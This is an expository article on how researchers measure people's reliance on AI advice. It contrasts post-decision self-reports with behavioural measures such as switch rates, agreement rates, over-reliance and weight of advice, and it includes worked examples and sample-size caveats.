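# Measuring reliance on AI advice by asking users and by observing what they accept

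## What reliance is and how advice experiments record it

Reliance on AI advice means acting on an AI system's recommendation and so making a different decision than one would have made without it. It can occur wherever a system proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision, as in medical diagnosis, lending or bail. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed over 100 papers on such decisions in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*. Usually the system offers a prediction, which the person may follow or ignore. Because the advice is sometimes wrong, researchers look for both over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice.

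Researchers can measure how much someone relied on advice in two main ways. They can ask the person after each decision, which gives a post-decision report, or infer reliance from the record of which advice the person accepted and rejected.

Suppose a doctor sees a patient with a cough, the AI system on her screen proposes pneumonia, and she clicks "accept". At least four different situations could produce the same log entry. She may have leaned towards bronchitis and changed her mind when she saw the proposal, or settled on pneumonia before it appeared. She may never have opened the X-ray, because the system is usually right. Or she may have doubted the proposal but had no time to check it. She relied on the advice if she changed her mind, but not if she had already settled on pneumonia. If she never opened the X-ray, whether she relied on the advice depends on what she would have concluded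 from the X-ray, which neither she nor anyone else knows.

### Trust and reliance

John Lee and Katrina See defined trust in 2004 as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) adopts this classic definition. Reliance is behaviour, specifically what the person does with the advice.

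Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who uses COMPAS, software that rates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The judge may distrust it after a bad experience but still base a sentence on it, because there is no alternative or to pass on some of the responsibility. A doctor with a full waiting room may likewise rely on a system she distrusts. Conversely, a doctor may trust a system but still overrule it on a condition she has treated for twenty years.

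In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students about sources of help and found both trust without reliance and reliance without trust. The students trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them, for fear of looking incompetent. They expected AI systems to make mistakes but used them heavily because they were private and always available. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one student explained. Eight interviews can show that these combinations occur, but not how common they are. The evidence of reliance was also self-reported, with no log of what the students did. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also cites several earlier studies to support the point that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system. Trust scores and reliance rates are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

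### The decision without the advice

The definition of reliance compares two decisions: the one a person made with the advice, and the one the same person would have made on the same case without it. The second decision is a counterfactual, since it never took place. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, express the comparison as a conditional probability:

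γ = Pr(a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H)

Here a is the final decision, y^AI is the advice, and y^H is the person's own decision before seeing the advice. The reliance level γ is the probability that the person follows the advice when it differs from her own decision. When the two are the same, reliance is undefined, because she reaches the same answer whichever she follows. Guo and colleagues also assume that the person can form her own view and consults the advice before making her final decision.

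Most of the decisions that match an AI's advice can be ones users would have made without it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The AI's predictions were right in 92.5% of cases. In one condition, participants first decided alone and saw the prediction only if it contradicted them. Their initial decisions matched the prediction in 89.38% of the cases where the AI was right and 25.58% of those where it was wrong, or about 85% of cases overall. When the AI contradicted them, they switched to its answer 43.58% of the time. These figures imply that about 91% of all final decisions matched the AI's prediction but the advice had changed only about 7%, so treating the 91% as reliance would overstate it by a factor of about thirteen.

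People also do not always look at the advice. In another experiment by the same team, 80 participants could press a key to see the AI's prediction, and they did so in only 26.51% of the trials where they had that choice. In the other trials, a participant's decision could still match a prediction they had not seen.

Neither asking users nor observing what they accept shows what a person would have decided without the advice. A record of final decisions contains only what people did after seeing the advice. An initial decision, collected before the advice is shown, is a close but imperfect substitute, because the person may have known that advice was coming and might have revised the decision on a second look even without it. A report collected after the decision depends on the person's guess about what she would have done.

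Under this definition, a person can defer completely to advice in a single case without relying on it. If the doctor who never opened the X-ray would have diagnosed pneumonia after looking at it, the advice did not change her diagnosis, so she did not rely on it. Her habit of deferring can be seen only over a series of cases, in some of which the advice differs from what she would have concluded. This is one reason experiments use dozens of trials and include wrong advice.

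### The standard experiment

Experiments on AI advice usually adapt an older design called the judge-advisor system, in which one person (the judge) hears an advisor and then makes the final decision. The psychologists Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley studied this system in 1995. In the AI version, the AI is the advisor. A full trial has six steps, three of them optional.

1. **Case.** The participant sees the material for the decision, such as an X-ray or a pair of faces. The researcher normally knows the right answer.
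2. **Initial decision (optional).** The participant decides without help and often rates their confidence. Researchers who infer reliance from behaviour take their baseline here.
3. **Advice.** The AI's recommendation appears, sometimes with an explanation.
4. **Final decision.** The participant decides with the advice in view. This is the main behavioural record: whether the decision equals the advice and, if there was an initial decision, whether the participant changed it.
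5. **Feedback (optional).** The participant learns the right answer, and so whether the advice was correct.
6. **Question (optional).** The participant reports on their reliance on that piece of advice or on their trust in the system. Researchers who ask take their data here.

In some studies, participants answer the question before they receive feedback. The order matters because someone who has just learned that the advice was wrong may judge the system and their own use of it differently.

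An experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) followed this pattern closely. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted. Finally, they predicted again and rated their confidence again. An ordinary log doesn't show whether participants looked at the advice, but having them pick out the features gives some evidence that they did.

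In a two-step procedure, participants make an initial decision before seeing the AI's advice; in a one-step procedure, they see the advice from the start. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) call these procedures sequential and concurrent, and describe the drawbacks of each. The two-step procedure lets the researcher see whether participants change their minds, but many real tools save time by showing their recommendation immediately. The one-step procedure is closer to how those tools work, but a participant who agrees with the advice may have followed it or reached the same answer independently.

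Tejeda and colleagues estimated what people would have answered without AI help. They had 60 people classify blurred or noisy images in alternating blocks with and without help, and used the blocks without help to estimate each person's skill and each image's difficulty. From these estimates they calculated how likely the person was to have given each possible answer unaided, and so how often the person must have switched answers. The result is still an inference, and its accuracy depends on the assumptions about skill and difficulty.

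*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes two other timings. Advice can appear only when the user asks for it, as in the face-matching experiment with the key, or it can appear after a delay.

### Three questions that go by the name of self-report

A study that "asked participants about reliance" may have asked any of three things.

"Did you rely on this advice?" is a question about a past act. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI's help. They recorded whether people followed the advice and also asked them how much the AI had influenced their decisions. Because that question covered several decisions, an answer cannot be compared with any single acceptance or rejection. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also uses both kinds of measure, and reports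 a moderate correlation between a "subjective reliance" score and people's tendency to follow the AI.

The question "Do you trust this system?" is about an attitude. The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which McGrath, Lack and colleagues tested on current kinds of AI in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025). People rate its twelve items, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am wary of the system", from 1 to 7, and none of the items mentions a decision. Answering twelve items after every case would interrupt the task and might alter it, so researchers usually give the scale at the end of a block, and McGrath and colleagues devised a three-item version for repeated use.

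The question "Would you rely on it in future?" is about an intention. McGrath and colleagues also measured intentions, with items such as "I would follow the system's recommendation." In their first study, 270 people read a short description of a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical app, and their trust scores strongly predicted their intentions. But no participant received advice on a decision of their own, so the result links one questionnaire answer to another and doesn't show what people would have done.

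In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard for 134 industrial decision-makers. A dashboard makes no recommendation that a user could accept or reject, so they measured "intended reliance", the stated willingness to use the system for later decisions, and treated it as a precursor to reliance.

A scale's name is a poor guide to what it measures. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires, describes a scale of "reliance behaviors" that sorts people's answers into reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. It measures how people work with a system, not the share of decisions that the system changed. The review also separates dependency from both trust and reliance, because the dependency scale covers such things as preoccupation with the tool. To know what a study measured, a reader needs the wording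 of the item and the point in the experiment at which participants answered it.

### What a trust model is

Some researchers go beyond scoring each person and build a trust model, a formal model that estimates a user's trust over time and predicts the user's later reports or choices. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, by Li, Lu and Yin, presents one example. These models treat trust as a latent state, an unobserved quantity inferred from reports, choices or both.

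A reliable trust model meets three conditions. It predicts data that weren't used to fit it, such as later trials or new users. Its parameters are recoverable, meaning that fitting the model to simulated users with known parameter values gives back roughly those values. And its estimate measures what it is named after. A model can predict choices accurately without meeting this last condition, because the name of its latent state doesn't affect its predictions. The central quantity in the model by Tejeda and colleagues is the probability that a participant switches to the AI's answer when their own differs. They tested the model on held-out trials and compared its estimates with a two-step experiment on 75 other people, where switches could be observed. The patterns were similar, which is good evidence that the model captures switching. Tejeda and colleagues also describe this probability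 as a tendency to trust the advice, but the evidence for that interpretation is much weaker, since people switch for reasons other than trust.

### What studies measure at present

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Twenty used a two-step procedure and four used a one-step procedure, including two that used both. The table gives the review's counts for the main measures.

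| Measure | Studies (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Switching to correct advice after a wrong initial decision | 10 |
| Keeping a correct initial decision against wrong advice | 9 |
| Trust in the system, by questionnaire or rating | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement rate (share of all final decisions that equal the advice) | 8 |
| Switch rate (share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the advice) | 8 |
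| Confidence in one's own decision, by rating | 8 |

Raees and Papangelis list no questions about whether a participant relied on a given piece of advice. In these experiments, researchers observed reliance and asked about trust. If participants' reports diverge from their behaviour, the gap may come from the difference between asking and observing, or equally from the difference between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is an act. The review cannot show how often researchers ask about reliance directly, because it included only studies with a behavioural measure.

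Studies also use "over-reliance" to mean different things. Ten of the 22 studies compare the final decision with the advice in all cases, while ten others count only cases in which the initial decision and the advice differed in correctness. If a participant makes a mistake alone, sees the AI make the same mistake, and keeps the answer, the first approach counts this as over-reliance. The second approach follows the counterfactual definition and excludes the case, because there is no sign that the advice changed anything.

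## Asking people after each decision

A researcher who wants a report after each decision has to choose what the question refers to, how to word it, what scale to offer, whether to ask before or after the user learns the outcome, and how often to ask. A careless choice can produce answers that measure something other than reliance.

### What the question refers to

A question can be about one piece of advice or about the system in general. Participants in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) rated their confidence in each recommendation from 0 to 100. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked users how much they trusted the AI, given all their experience with it so far. A user can answer the two questions very differently, for instance when a system she trusts makes a recommendation she finds odd.

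Neither question is about reliance. A doctor may be fully confident in a recommendation because it matches the diagnosis she had already made. To learn about reliance, a researcher has to ask how the advice affected the decision. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did this with the questionnaire item "How much did the AI influence your decisions?", answered from 1 to 5. Changing "your decisions" to "this decision" adapts the item to a single case. Questions about usefulness can't replace this one. For example, *More Isn't Always Better* includes an item on whether the AI helped participants organise their thoughts, and someone could answer yes after rejecting all of its advice.

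### Wording and scale

Most researchers write their own trust questions, according to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, and often use a single question about how far the person trusts the system. People then have to decide what "trust" means. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), Dekarske, Bales and colleagues had 65 students rate their trust in a robot arm without defining the word, and afterwards asked what had changed their trust. About 85% of the answers mentioned the robot's accuracy or where it had placed things, though one student was unsure what trust meant. The students probably thought of performance because that was what varied. People rating a system that also handles private data could think of other things. Srinivasan and Thomason narrowed the meaning by asking about trust in the AI to help with the task.

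They also chose an 11-point scale, from 0 to 10, so that users could report smaller changes than a 5-point or 7-point scale allows. Other researchers ask people to mark any point on a line with labelled ends. A simpler method asks only whether trust has increased, decreased or stayed the same since the last answer. Users can answer in a moment, but their answers show only the direction of a change, not its size, and a missed answer leaves a gap in the sequence.

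A trust rating is easier to interpret alongside a rating of self-confidence. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes two questions that John Lee and Neville Moray introduced in 1994, one about trust in the system and one about confidence in doing the task alone. On their account, people rely on a system when they trust it more than they trust themselves. A user who rates her trust at 6 out of 10 might therefore rely on the system if she is guessing, but not if she is sure of her own answer.

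### Before or after the outcome

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how people's trust ratings change just after they learn the outcome. They showed 75 people 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each of 40 later trials, participants saw two pictures and chose the one they remembered. They then saw an automated aid's recommendation, chose again, and learned whether their final answer was right. Finally, they marked their trust in the aid on a line, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

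Yang and colleagues subtracted each rating from the next, which gave 39 changes per participant. The table shows the average change for each combination of answers and advice. It leaves out two combinations in which participants abandoned an answer that the aid agreed with, because these were too rare to analyse.

| Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
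| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice lowered trust by more than right advice raised it. Among participants who were right at first, wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if they ended up wrong and 3.7 if they ended up right, although the advice was equally bad. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. They also found a contrast effect, which means judging something differently because of what it is compared with. Right advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the participant had been wrong alone, but only 1.2 when the participant had already been right. Wrong advice lowered trust slightly more when the participant had been right alone than when both had been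 wrong (5.0 points against 4.2), but this expected difference was only marginally significant. Right advice was also expected to raise trust more when the final answer was right, but that difference was not significant.

The contrast effect is an error if "trust" means expecting the aid to be accurate. If it means expecting the aid to help, a larger rise in trust is reasonable, because advice that corrects a mistake helps more than advice that repeats a right answer. The evidence for outcome bias may also have another explanation. Participants who started right and ended wrong had switched to the aid's answer, while those who ended right had ignored it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the first group lost more trust because of the bad result or because they had followed bad advice.

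A trust rating given after feedback depends partly on whether the person has just followed the advice. Following wrong advice lowers the rating more than rejecting it does. If a researcher compared each rating with the decision just before it, people who had followed wrong advice would seem to trust the system less than those who had rejected the advice.

Feedback can also distort reports about reliance. Yang and colleagues describe hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome overestimate how likely they had thought it was. A user who learns that the advice was right may come to believe she agreed with it all along. Researchers should therefore ask about reliance on a particular piece of advice before giving feedback. To predict the next decision, they should ask about trust in the system after feedback, because the user takes what she has learned into the next case. A study that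 needs both answers has to interrupt the user twice.

Srinivasan and Thomason point out that most real settings don't reveal the right answer immediately, and that users may still adjust their trust according to how sure they are of their own decision. Users' reports in these settings therefore reflect their guesses about whether the advice was right.

### How often to ask

When people rate their trust often, researchers can link a change in trust to a particular event. In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, described by Yang and colleagues, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust after each of 60 trials. The ratings rose slowly and fell sharply at the two trials with pump faults. Trust also fell sharply after a failure in a later study in which people rated their trust only five times. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*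 (2026), participants rated their trust in each AI advisor after each of six games. Each game contained several recommendations, so a rating cannot be matched to any one of them.

Asking more questions after each decision also takes more time and may change how people decide. For this reason, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* asked only about confidence during the task and left its questionnaire on mental burden until the end.

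Researchers can instead let users change a rating whenever they wish. Dekarske and colleagues had students command a simulated robot arm to move blocks on a space station, with a trust slider below the video of the arm. One version of the robot's software always put the blocks in the right place, and another misplaced half of them. The students moved the slider during only 556 of 2,061 robot actions, or 27%. They usually waited for the outcome, and the researchers estimated from a statistical model that ratings were about seven times as frequent after the robot had placed a block as before, and about ten times as frequent for the last block in a set of four.

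Users who choose when to give a rating can work without being interrupted, and they give it soon after whatever prompted it. But when a user doesn't move the slider, her trust may be unchanged or she may be too busy to report a change. The students had only about ten seconds before the robot's next action, and they gave most of their ratings during the last action of a set, when nothing followed immediately. A researcher who needs a rating for every decision would have to prompt users for it.

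### Three usable questions

The following questions suit a task in which the AI recommends one answer. The first two belong before feedback and the third after it.

1. "Which of these describes your decision on this case?" The options are: I had already reached the AI's answer; I changed my answer to the AI's; I had no answer and took the AI's; I considered the AI's answer and rejected it; I did not consider the AI's answer. This question distinguishes ways of reaching the same decision. It cannot show whether the user remembers correctly, or what she would have decided without the advice.
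2. "How much did the AI's recommendation influence this decision?" The scale runs from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The answer shows how much weight the user believes she gave the advice. It doesn't show the direction of the influence: a doctor who checks an X-ray again because of a recommendation, and then rejects the recommendation, could reasonably answer 7.
3. "Based on all the cases so far, how much do you trust the AI to help you with this task?" The scale again runs from 0 to 10. The answer shows the user's attitude as she starts the next case. It cannot show whether the last piece of advice changed anything.

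### A model protocol

Srinivasan and Thomason provide a good example of how to study trust over time. Each of their users worked through 30 problems of one kind. Members of the public answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses. Without help, the public was right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%, so good advice could improve both groups' accuracy.

For each problem, the user first made a decision alone. The buttons stayed locked for ten seconds to make users read the question before answering. The AI's prediction then appeared with a confidence level, such as 85%, and the user made a final decision. After learning the right answer, the user rated their trust in the AI based on all the problems so far. The paper's text describes these ratings as whole numbers from 0 to 10, but its screenshot shows 70 out of 100.

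The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control how often it was right. One version had accurate confidence levels, so about 85% of the predictions it made with 85% confidence were correct. Another version was overconfident.

Srinivasan and Thomason used the rating from one problem to predict behaviour in the next. If Tᵢ is the trust rating after case i, the order of events is:

decision i → feedback on case i → Tᵢ → decision i + 1

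Users gave the trust rating Tᵢ after decision i, so it cannot have affected that decision. It also reflects their reaction to the outcome, including to having followed bad advice. But it is the latest measure of trust before decision i + 1. The first case has no earlier rating, so 30 problems give at most 29 pairs of a rating and the next decision. Srinivasan and Thomason also dropped cases in which the initial decision already matched the advice, because users almost always kept their answer in those cases. They then grouped the remaining cases by the previous trust rating and calculated the switch rate in each group.

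If users give the rating before they switch, the switch cannot have caused the rating, but this does not prove that trust caused the switch. A run of good recommendations could both raise the rating and teach the user that switching helps. The next case may also be harder, or the AI's stated confidence higher. The analysis has to account for these differences, and the protocol records enough information to do so.

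### What a report can add to a log

When a doctor accepts an AI's proposal of pneumonia, the log doesn't record how she reached her decision. Asking her afterward lets her say whether the AI persuaded her, she already agreed, or she wasn't paying attention. Recording her diagnosis before she sees the proposal would show whether she changed her mind or already agreed, but not whether she looked at the evidence again.

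Users' reports can add detail about how AI advice influenced their thinking. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At random, physicians saw a single recommended treatment, several options to consider, or options to avoid. After each case, they ticked which of eight kinds of influence the AI had had on their thinking, such as giving them an initial plan, making them second-guess their own plan, or prompting them to reassess the patient.

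Physicians who saw a single recommendation were significantly more likely to report that it gave them an initial plan or made them second-guess their own. They also reported reassessing the patient more, but that difference was not significant. One physician wrote that they spent longer on a patient because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." Nobody can check whether an individual answer is accurate, but because the physicians were randomly assigned to groups, differences between the groups are likely to come from the form of the advice.

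Such influence is easy to miss in a log that records only whether a physician followed the advice, because a modified version of the recommendation would count as a rejection. The treatments formed a grid, with fluids on one side and drugs that raise blood pressure on the other. When the single recommendation was poor, physicians chose a treatment next to it on the grid in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without the AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but it fits the physicians' accounts of using the advice as a starting point.

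People can also report how much the advice influenced them in a single case. When a decision has only two options, observing one case shows only whether the person switched, so a researcher needs many cases to calculate a rate. A doctor who sees a rare disease twice a year has too few cases for a meaningful switch rate, but after each one she can still report that the advice influenced her slightly or a great deal.

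### Errors in reports

These advantages depend on people knowing what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, and are sometimes unaware that something has affected their response. They proposed that people explain their behaviour using general beliefs about what would plausibly cause it. On this view, a doctor who believes that experts make up their own minds will report little influence, whether or not the AI's advice changed the decision.

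Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also reanalysed a related experiment and found that its participants did have some access to their reasons. Other psychologists defended verbal reports as valuable data when combined with other evidence. The useful question is therefore when people can report accurately. It seems safer to ask a user what answer she had in mind a minute ago than why she changed it.

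When people have limited insight into what influences them, the influence they report differs from the measured change in their judgments. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated products after seeing a description, and again after each of two further sources, an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves. The change in ratings showed how much each source had moved them. Participants considered the reviews more helpful, and often underestimated the influence of the summaries. This suggests limited insight, but helpfulness is not the same as influence, since a person can know that a summary swayed her and still find it unhelpful.

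Users who answer "I already thought so" may also be sincere but wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) cites research in which people confuse a helper's knowledge with their own. To check for this, a researcher can give the same cases to a comparable group without advice. If 80% of advised users say they reached the AI's answer before seeing it, but only 60% of the unaided group reach it, many of those claims are probably false.

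People can also justify a decision afterwards by making their account fit the decision or its result. Yang and colleagues suggest that participants protected their self-esteem by giving the aid too little credit when its advice led them to a right answer. If users do the same when they report reliance, they will report less influence after a success and more after a failure. Asking a random half of users before they get feedback and the rest after it would reveal this shift.

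Some users may understate the AI's influence because they want to look independent. In a two-step procedure, where users answer before and after seeing the AI's advice, these users would switch to the AI's answer and then report that it had no effect. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), an experiment on how people want to appear, uses a two-step procedure with advice from a model whose stated accuracy was 85%. Users could also report no effect because they didn't notice the influence, so a researcher would also need to vary who sees the reports. If users admit to more influence when their answers are anonymous, concern for their image is the more likely explanation.

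Ratings can also carry over from one case to the next. The slider in the study by Dekarske and colleagues stayed where the student had last left it, so doing nothing repeated the old rating. The typical sign of carryover is a long run of identical values, especially one that continues through obviously wrong advice. But similar ratings in a row can be accurate, because attitudes persist. Lee and Moray's model of trust used the previous rating to predict the next. Starting the slider at a random position can help distinguish carryover from a stable attitude. If the answers follow the starting position, users are not really giving a new rating. However, Dekarske and colleagues warn that resetting the slider may itself prompt people to rate.

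People also use scales differently, so one user's 7 may mean the same as another's 5. In the data, some users keep their ratings within a narrow band or always rate higher than others with similar experience. In the recognition study, participants whose aid was 70% reliable gave an average rating of 56.6 after the last trial, with a standard deviation of 25.7. Part of that spread must come from real differences in trust, but we can't tell how much from a single rating per person.

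Differences in how people use the scale matter most when researchers pool ratings from different users, as Srinivasan and Thomason did. Someone who always gives low ratings supplies many of the "low trust" cases, so a difference between trust levels may partly be a difference between people. Subtracting each user's average rating removes constant differences in how people use the scale, but it also removes real differences in how much they trust the system. Analysing each user separately requires many more cases. When Srinivasan and Thomason did this in their tests of explanations, most comparisons at low or high trust had fewer than ten users left.

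Fatigue tends to produce faster answers, less variation and more skipped questions towards the end of a session. The burden depends on the task as well as the number of questions. The 40 recognition trials took people in the laboratory about nine minutes, while the physicians in the sepsis study typically spent almost two minutes on each case and saw no more than six. Ratings can also flatten because trust usually stabilises with experience, as Yang and colleagues note. One way to check for fatigue is to include wrong advice near the end, which should still lower an attentive user's rating. Asking after a random selection of cases reduces the burden, provided that users cannot predict which ones.

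## Inferring reliance from accept and reject records

A record of decisions does not depend on what users remember or are willing to admit. In a two-step procedure, the record contains the user's initial decision, the AI's advice and the user's final decision for each case. Researchers calculate rates from these entries, and the same behaviour can look like heavy reliance or none at all depending on which cases they count.

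### Agreement and switching

Suppose a user decides N cases. Her initial decision matches the advice in M of them, which leaves D = N − M initial disagreements. She changes to the AI's answer in S of those. If she never abandons an answer that the AI agrees with, then:

match rate = M / N

agreement rate = (M + S) / N

switch rate = S / D

The switch rate is an estimate of γ, the reliance level in the definition by Guo and colleagues. One equation connects the three rates:

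agreement rate = match rate + (1 − match rate) × switch rate

Two invented users show how far the agreement rate and the switch rate can diverge. Each decides 20 cases with two possible answers, and the AI is right in 15 of them. User A's initial decision matches the advice in 12 cases. In the other eight, A switches in four of the five cases where the AI is right and in one of the three where it is wrong. User B's initial decision matches the advice in 18 cases. The AI is right in one of the other two and wrong in the other, and B switches in neither.

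| Measure | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 12/20 = 60% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Agreement rate | 17/20 = 85% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Switch rate | 5/8 = 62.5% | 0/2 = 0% |
| Switches as a share of all cases | 5/20 = 25% | 0/20 = 0% |
| Accuracy of initial decisions | 13/20 = 65% | 15/20 = 75% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16/20 = 80% | 15/20 = 75% |

B relies on the AI slightly more than A does when reliance is measured by agreement rate, but the advice changed five of A's answers and none of B's.

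The names of measures don't prevent this confusion. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, an experiment with ChatGPT, uses "behavioral reliance" for the share of final answers that match the chatbot's recommendation, which is an agreement rate. It codes changes towards the advice separately. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve measures from earlier work, four of which ignore the user's initial decision. It also uses "switch rate" for changes of answer divided by all recommendations given, which would be 25% for A instead of 62.5%. Both figures are useful, because the 25% shows how much the advice altered A's work as a whole and the 62.5% shows how readily A gives way when the AI disagrees.

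The gap between agreement and influence also appears among professionals. Campagner and colleagues analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies of medical diagnosis. Agreement with the AI reached 81%. They also calculated an influence index by scoring how closely the final decisions agreed with the AI and subtracting the same score for the initial decisions. Its highest value across the four studies was 0.27. The two figures use different scales, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but much of the agreement evidently existed before the clinicians saw any advice.

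### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice

The switch rate counts a change for the worse in the same way as a change for the better. To separate them, researchers use over-reliance and under-reliance:

over-reliance = cases in which the user accepts wrong advice / cases in which the advice is wrong

under-reliance = cases in which the user rejects correct advice / cases in which the advice is correct

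B's final answer matches the AI's in four of the five cases where the AI is wrong, so B's over-reliance is 80% if we count all cases. It is 0% if we count only cases where B's initial answer differed from the AI's.

Raees and Papangelis give a third version, which divides harmful switches by all initial disagreements, including those in which the AI was right. User A's over-reliance is 60% over all cases with wrong advice (three of five), 33% over disagreements with wrong advice (one of three), or 12.5% over all disagreements (one of eight). Over-reliance rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

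Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that count only cases in which the initial decision and the advice differ in correctness:

relative AI reliance = wrong initial decisions changed to correct advice / all wrong initial decisions that met correct advice

relative self-reliance = correct initial decisions kept against wrong advice / all correct initial decisions that met wrong advice

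User A scores 4/5 = 80% on relative AI reliance and 2/3 = 67% on relative self-reliance. User B scores 0/1 = 0% and 1/1 = 100%. Like γ, both measures leave out cases where the user's initial answer matched the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues also doubt that "reliance" describes what happens when a user then abandons that answer.

In a two-option task, the two measures equal one minus the under-reliance rate and one minus the over-reliance rate, respectively, among cases where the user and the AI initially disagreed. With more options, a user can also switch from one wrong answer to another that the AI proposed. The switch rate counts this case, but neither of the two measures does.

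The two scores have to be read together, because a user who never switches has perfect relative self-reliance. A user who switches at random in 30% of disagreements scores about 30% on relative AI reliance and 70% on relative self-reliance. Random switching always gives a sum of about 100%, so we can conclude that a user tells good advice from bad only if the sum is clearly higher, as User A's is at 147%.

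This check changes the interpretation of the experiment that introduced the measures. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with an AI's help. Those who saw the advice without an explanation averaged 29.59% on relative AI reliance and 71.87% on relative self-reliance. They therefore switched to correct advice about 30% of the time and to wrong advice about 28% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the self-reliance figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but random switching would have produced almost the same results.

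A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. Their relative AI reliance was higher, at 38.87%, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05), while their relative self-reliance was almost the same, at 69.45%. They switched to correct advice about eight percentage points more often than to wrong advice, which is modest evidence that the explanations helped them distinguish the two.

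### Numerical judgements

When the answer is a number, a user can move part of the way towards the advice. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement)

If a user first values a car at $10,000, sees advice of $14,000 and settles on $11,000, the weight of advice is 1,000/4,000 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the advice made no difference, and 1 means the user adopted it completely. If the user moves away from the advice, to $9,000, the weight is −0.25. Campagner and colleagues give the formula with absolute values, which would change this to +0.25 and make a rejection look like partial acceptance.

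The measure is undefined when the initial judgement equals the advice, and it becomes unstable when the two are close. Someone who starts at $13,900 and ends at $14,200 has a weight of 3, although the change is small. Different kinds of behaviour can also produce the same average. A mean of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moves halfway to the advice, or from one in which half adopt it and half ignore it. In a two-option task, each weight is either 0 or 1, and the average is the switch rate.

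Like the switch rate, the weight of advice does not show whether the user was right to move towards the advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an online experiment with dermatologists, therefore calculates it separately for correct and incorrect advice. The dermatologists gave incorrect advice only very slightly less weight than correct advice (a standardised effect of 0.1).

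### How few cases are informative

User A made 20 decisions, but only the eight disagreements say anything about switching. The standard error of the switch rate, its typical error from chance alone, is:

√(0.625 × 0.375 / 8) ≈ 0.17

The standard error is 17 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, using Wilson's method for small samples, runs from about 31% to 86%. The measures that separate right from wrong advice use even fewer cases. For example, A's relative self-reliance is calculated from three decisions and has a standard error of about 27 points.

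B's record is even weaker evidence. B disagreed with the advice twice and never switched, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. This is misleading, because a user who switches half the time would produce the same record one time in four.

A researcher needs about 94 disagreements to bring the standard error of a switch rate like A's down to five percentage points. That takes 235 cases at A's match rate of 60% and 940 at B's match rate of 90%. Users and AIs that are better at the task agree more often, so measuring the user's reliance takes more cases.

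Pooling data from many users provides more disagreements, but decisions by the same person tend to be similar. A calculation that treats 800 disagreements from 100 people as if they came from 800 people will overstate the precision of the estimate.

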